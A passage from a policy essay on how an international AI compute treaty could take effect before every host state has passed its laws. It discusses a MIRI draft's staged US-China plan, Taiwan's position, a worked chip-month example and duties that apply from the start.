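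The MIRI draft includes a six-stage plan that starts with the United States and China. The newer version calls this plan a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. In the first stage, the two presidents issue a joint declaration, and their governments start tracking chips and exchanging limited information. In the second, each government confidentially tells the other every year about its most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of its data centres, and also gives notice of large training runs. Other countries can volunteer similar information in a standard format. In the third, the two powers negotiate limits and test ways of checking chip use. They put the full agreement into effect in the fourth. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe and then building it.

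The plan's second stage contains most of the reference agreement before any treaty exists, but the plan has no separate step for passing national laws. Without a reporting statute, the American government could give notice only of the training runs it happened to know about.

The full agreement phases in its duties by cluster size, which could help a state short of officials. Authorities start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. They have two years to find the rest. A parliament could follow the same order, starting with a short act that covers only the few largest sites.

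Taiwan's legislature could pass the necessary laws, but most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to its signing a treaty as one. Taiwan also makes most of the world's AI chips, so the agreement needs to cover it. Scher and colleagues propose copying its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI version would avoid the question of statehood, but it would depend on China tolerating it and the United States staying involved.

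### Ten host states over three years

An invented example shows how much the starting rule matters. Ten states together host a million H100s. Six have passed their laws when the agreement is signed, and the other four finish 9, 18, 24 and 30 months later. One version of the agreement takes effect only when all ten have passed their laws. The other takes effect immediately for the six and adds each remaining state when its law is ready. Nobody monitors a site until the agreement applies to it.

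| Host | H100s | Law ready | Unmonitored if the agreement waits for all ten | Unmonitored if it starts with six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six early states | 800,000 | At signature | Months 0–30 | Never |
| State G | 100,000 | Month 9 | Months 0–30 | Months 0–9 |
| State H | 60,000 | Month 18 | Months 0–30 | Months 0–18 |
| State I | 30,000 | Month 24 | Months 0–30 | Months 0–24 |
| State J | 10,000 | Month 30 | Months 0–30 | Months 0–30 |

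The unmonitored computing can be measured in chip-months, meaning one chip available for one month. Waiting for everyone leaves 1,000,000 × 30, or 30 million. Starting with six leaves 3 million:

$$(100{,}000 \times 9) + (60{,}000 \times 18) + (30{,}000 \times 24) + (10{,}000 \times 30) = 3{,}000{,}000$$

Starting early also leaves fewer chips unmonitored if a state never legislates. If State J never passes its law, the version that waits never starts, and all the chips stay unmonitored for the full 36 months. The version that starts with six states leaves only J's 10,000 chips unmonitored at the end.

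But 3 million chip-months is still a lot of computing. At half their peak rate, the chips in the four late states could complete 37 runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP before the laws were in place, three of them in State J. Companies might also build data centers where nobody was checking. If they added 200,000 chips in State J from month 6, the total would rise to 7.8 million chip-months, though that is only about a quarter of what waiting would leave unchecked.

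The result depends heavily on which states are late. Suppose State J hosts 500,000 of the million chips and the six early states only 310,000. Starting with those six would leave 17.7 million chip-months unmonitored, and they would have to reveal their companies' training runs while the largest host revealed nothing. They might well refuse. An early start makes sense when the late states host few chips, but the agreement should probably wait for the United States and China.

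### Binding law or early transparency?

Some proposals for US-China cooperation would start with much less than a treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, favours sharing limited information about emerging threats and about ways to test models for dangerous abilities. The governments could do this through their official dialogue and leave less sensitive subjects to unofficial meetings of experts. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes introducing a dialogue in phases, with groups of technical officials and industry representatives and reviews after incidents. Shih and colleagues say verification methods need more testing and more work with public authorities and industry, which early cooperation could provide.

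The case for binding law first is that owners who volunteer information leave out whatever they want to hide. Scher and colleagues argue that if owners were asked to submit their chips for monitoring, some would refuse. Even those who took part wouldn't trust each other, and the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. A modest first step can also reduce the pressure on governments to do more. The 1963 nuclear test ban did not cover underground tests, and governments did not agree on a treaty banning those until 1996.

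Asia Society supports starting with small steps on risks such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, but warns that leaders' approval without the support of capable agencies produces "a channel, not a process". The first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, relied on diplomats and White House staff and did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society expects the new process to take at least one to two years.

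The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Governments can share what they already know without a new law, and would learn to work together by doing so, but they can't share what companies haven't told them. Early transparency therefore seems worth having, as long as nobody mistakes it for verification. The governments could set an end date for the exchange, after which it would continue only if both had passed reporting laws. This would keep up the pressure to legislate, but a useful exchange could end because one parliament was late.

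### Duties that should not wait

Some duties should start on the day a state joins, even if its parliament has not yet passed the necessary laws. A government should declare its own clusters and training runs and let inspectors see them, because it already controls the machines. Military sites may need special procedures, but they should not be exempt just because the state lacks a law covering companies.

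A state without the laws should also not interfere with other states' satellites and sensors or hide sites from them. The MIRI draft includes this duty, in language borrowed from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Satellites matter most where inspectors have no right of entry, so a state without the laws has the least excuse for obstructing them.

Governments can also answer questions without a statute. Under the MIRI draft, a state must acknowledge another's concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. A foreign ministry can do this even if it can only report that it asked the company and the company refused. Other parties would at least know where to look next. The ministry should also name an office to handle these questions and regularly report progress on the bill.

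If a state doesn't protect whistleblowers, the other parties have a duty to protect its engineers. The MIRI draft requires them to offer asylum to people who report violations, and to their families. Many countries could do some of this under existing law, though Scher and colleagues note that refugee rules may need changing to cover AI whistleblowers.

These duties would also help other governments judge why a law was missing. A government with a slow parliament can still open its own data centres to inspectors and reply to a letter within five days. If it does neither, the other parties have good reason to doubt that the slow parliament explains the missing law.
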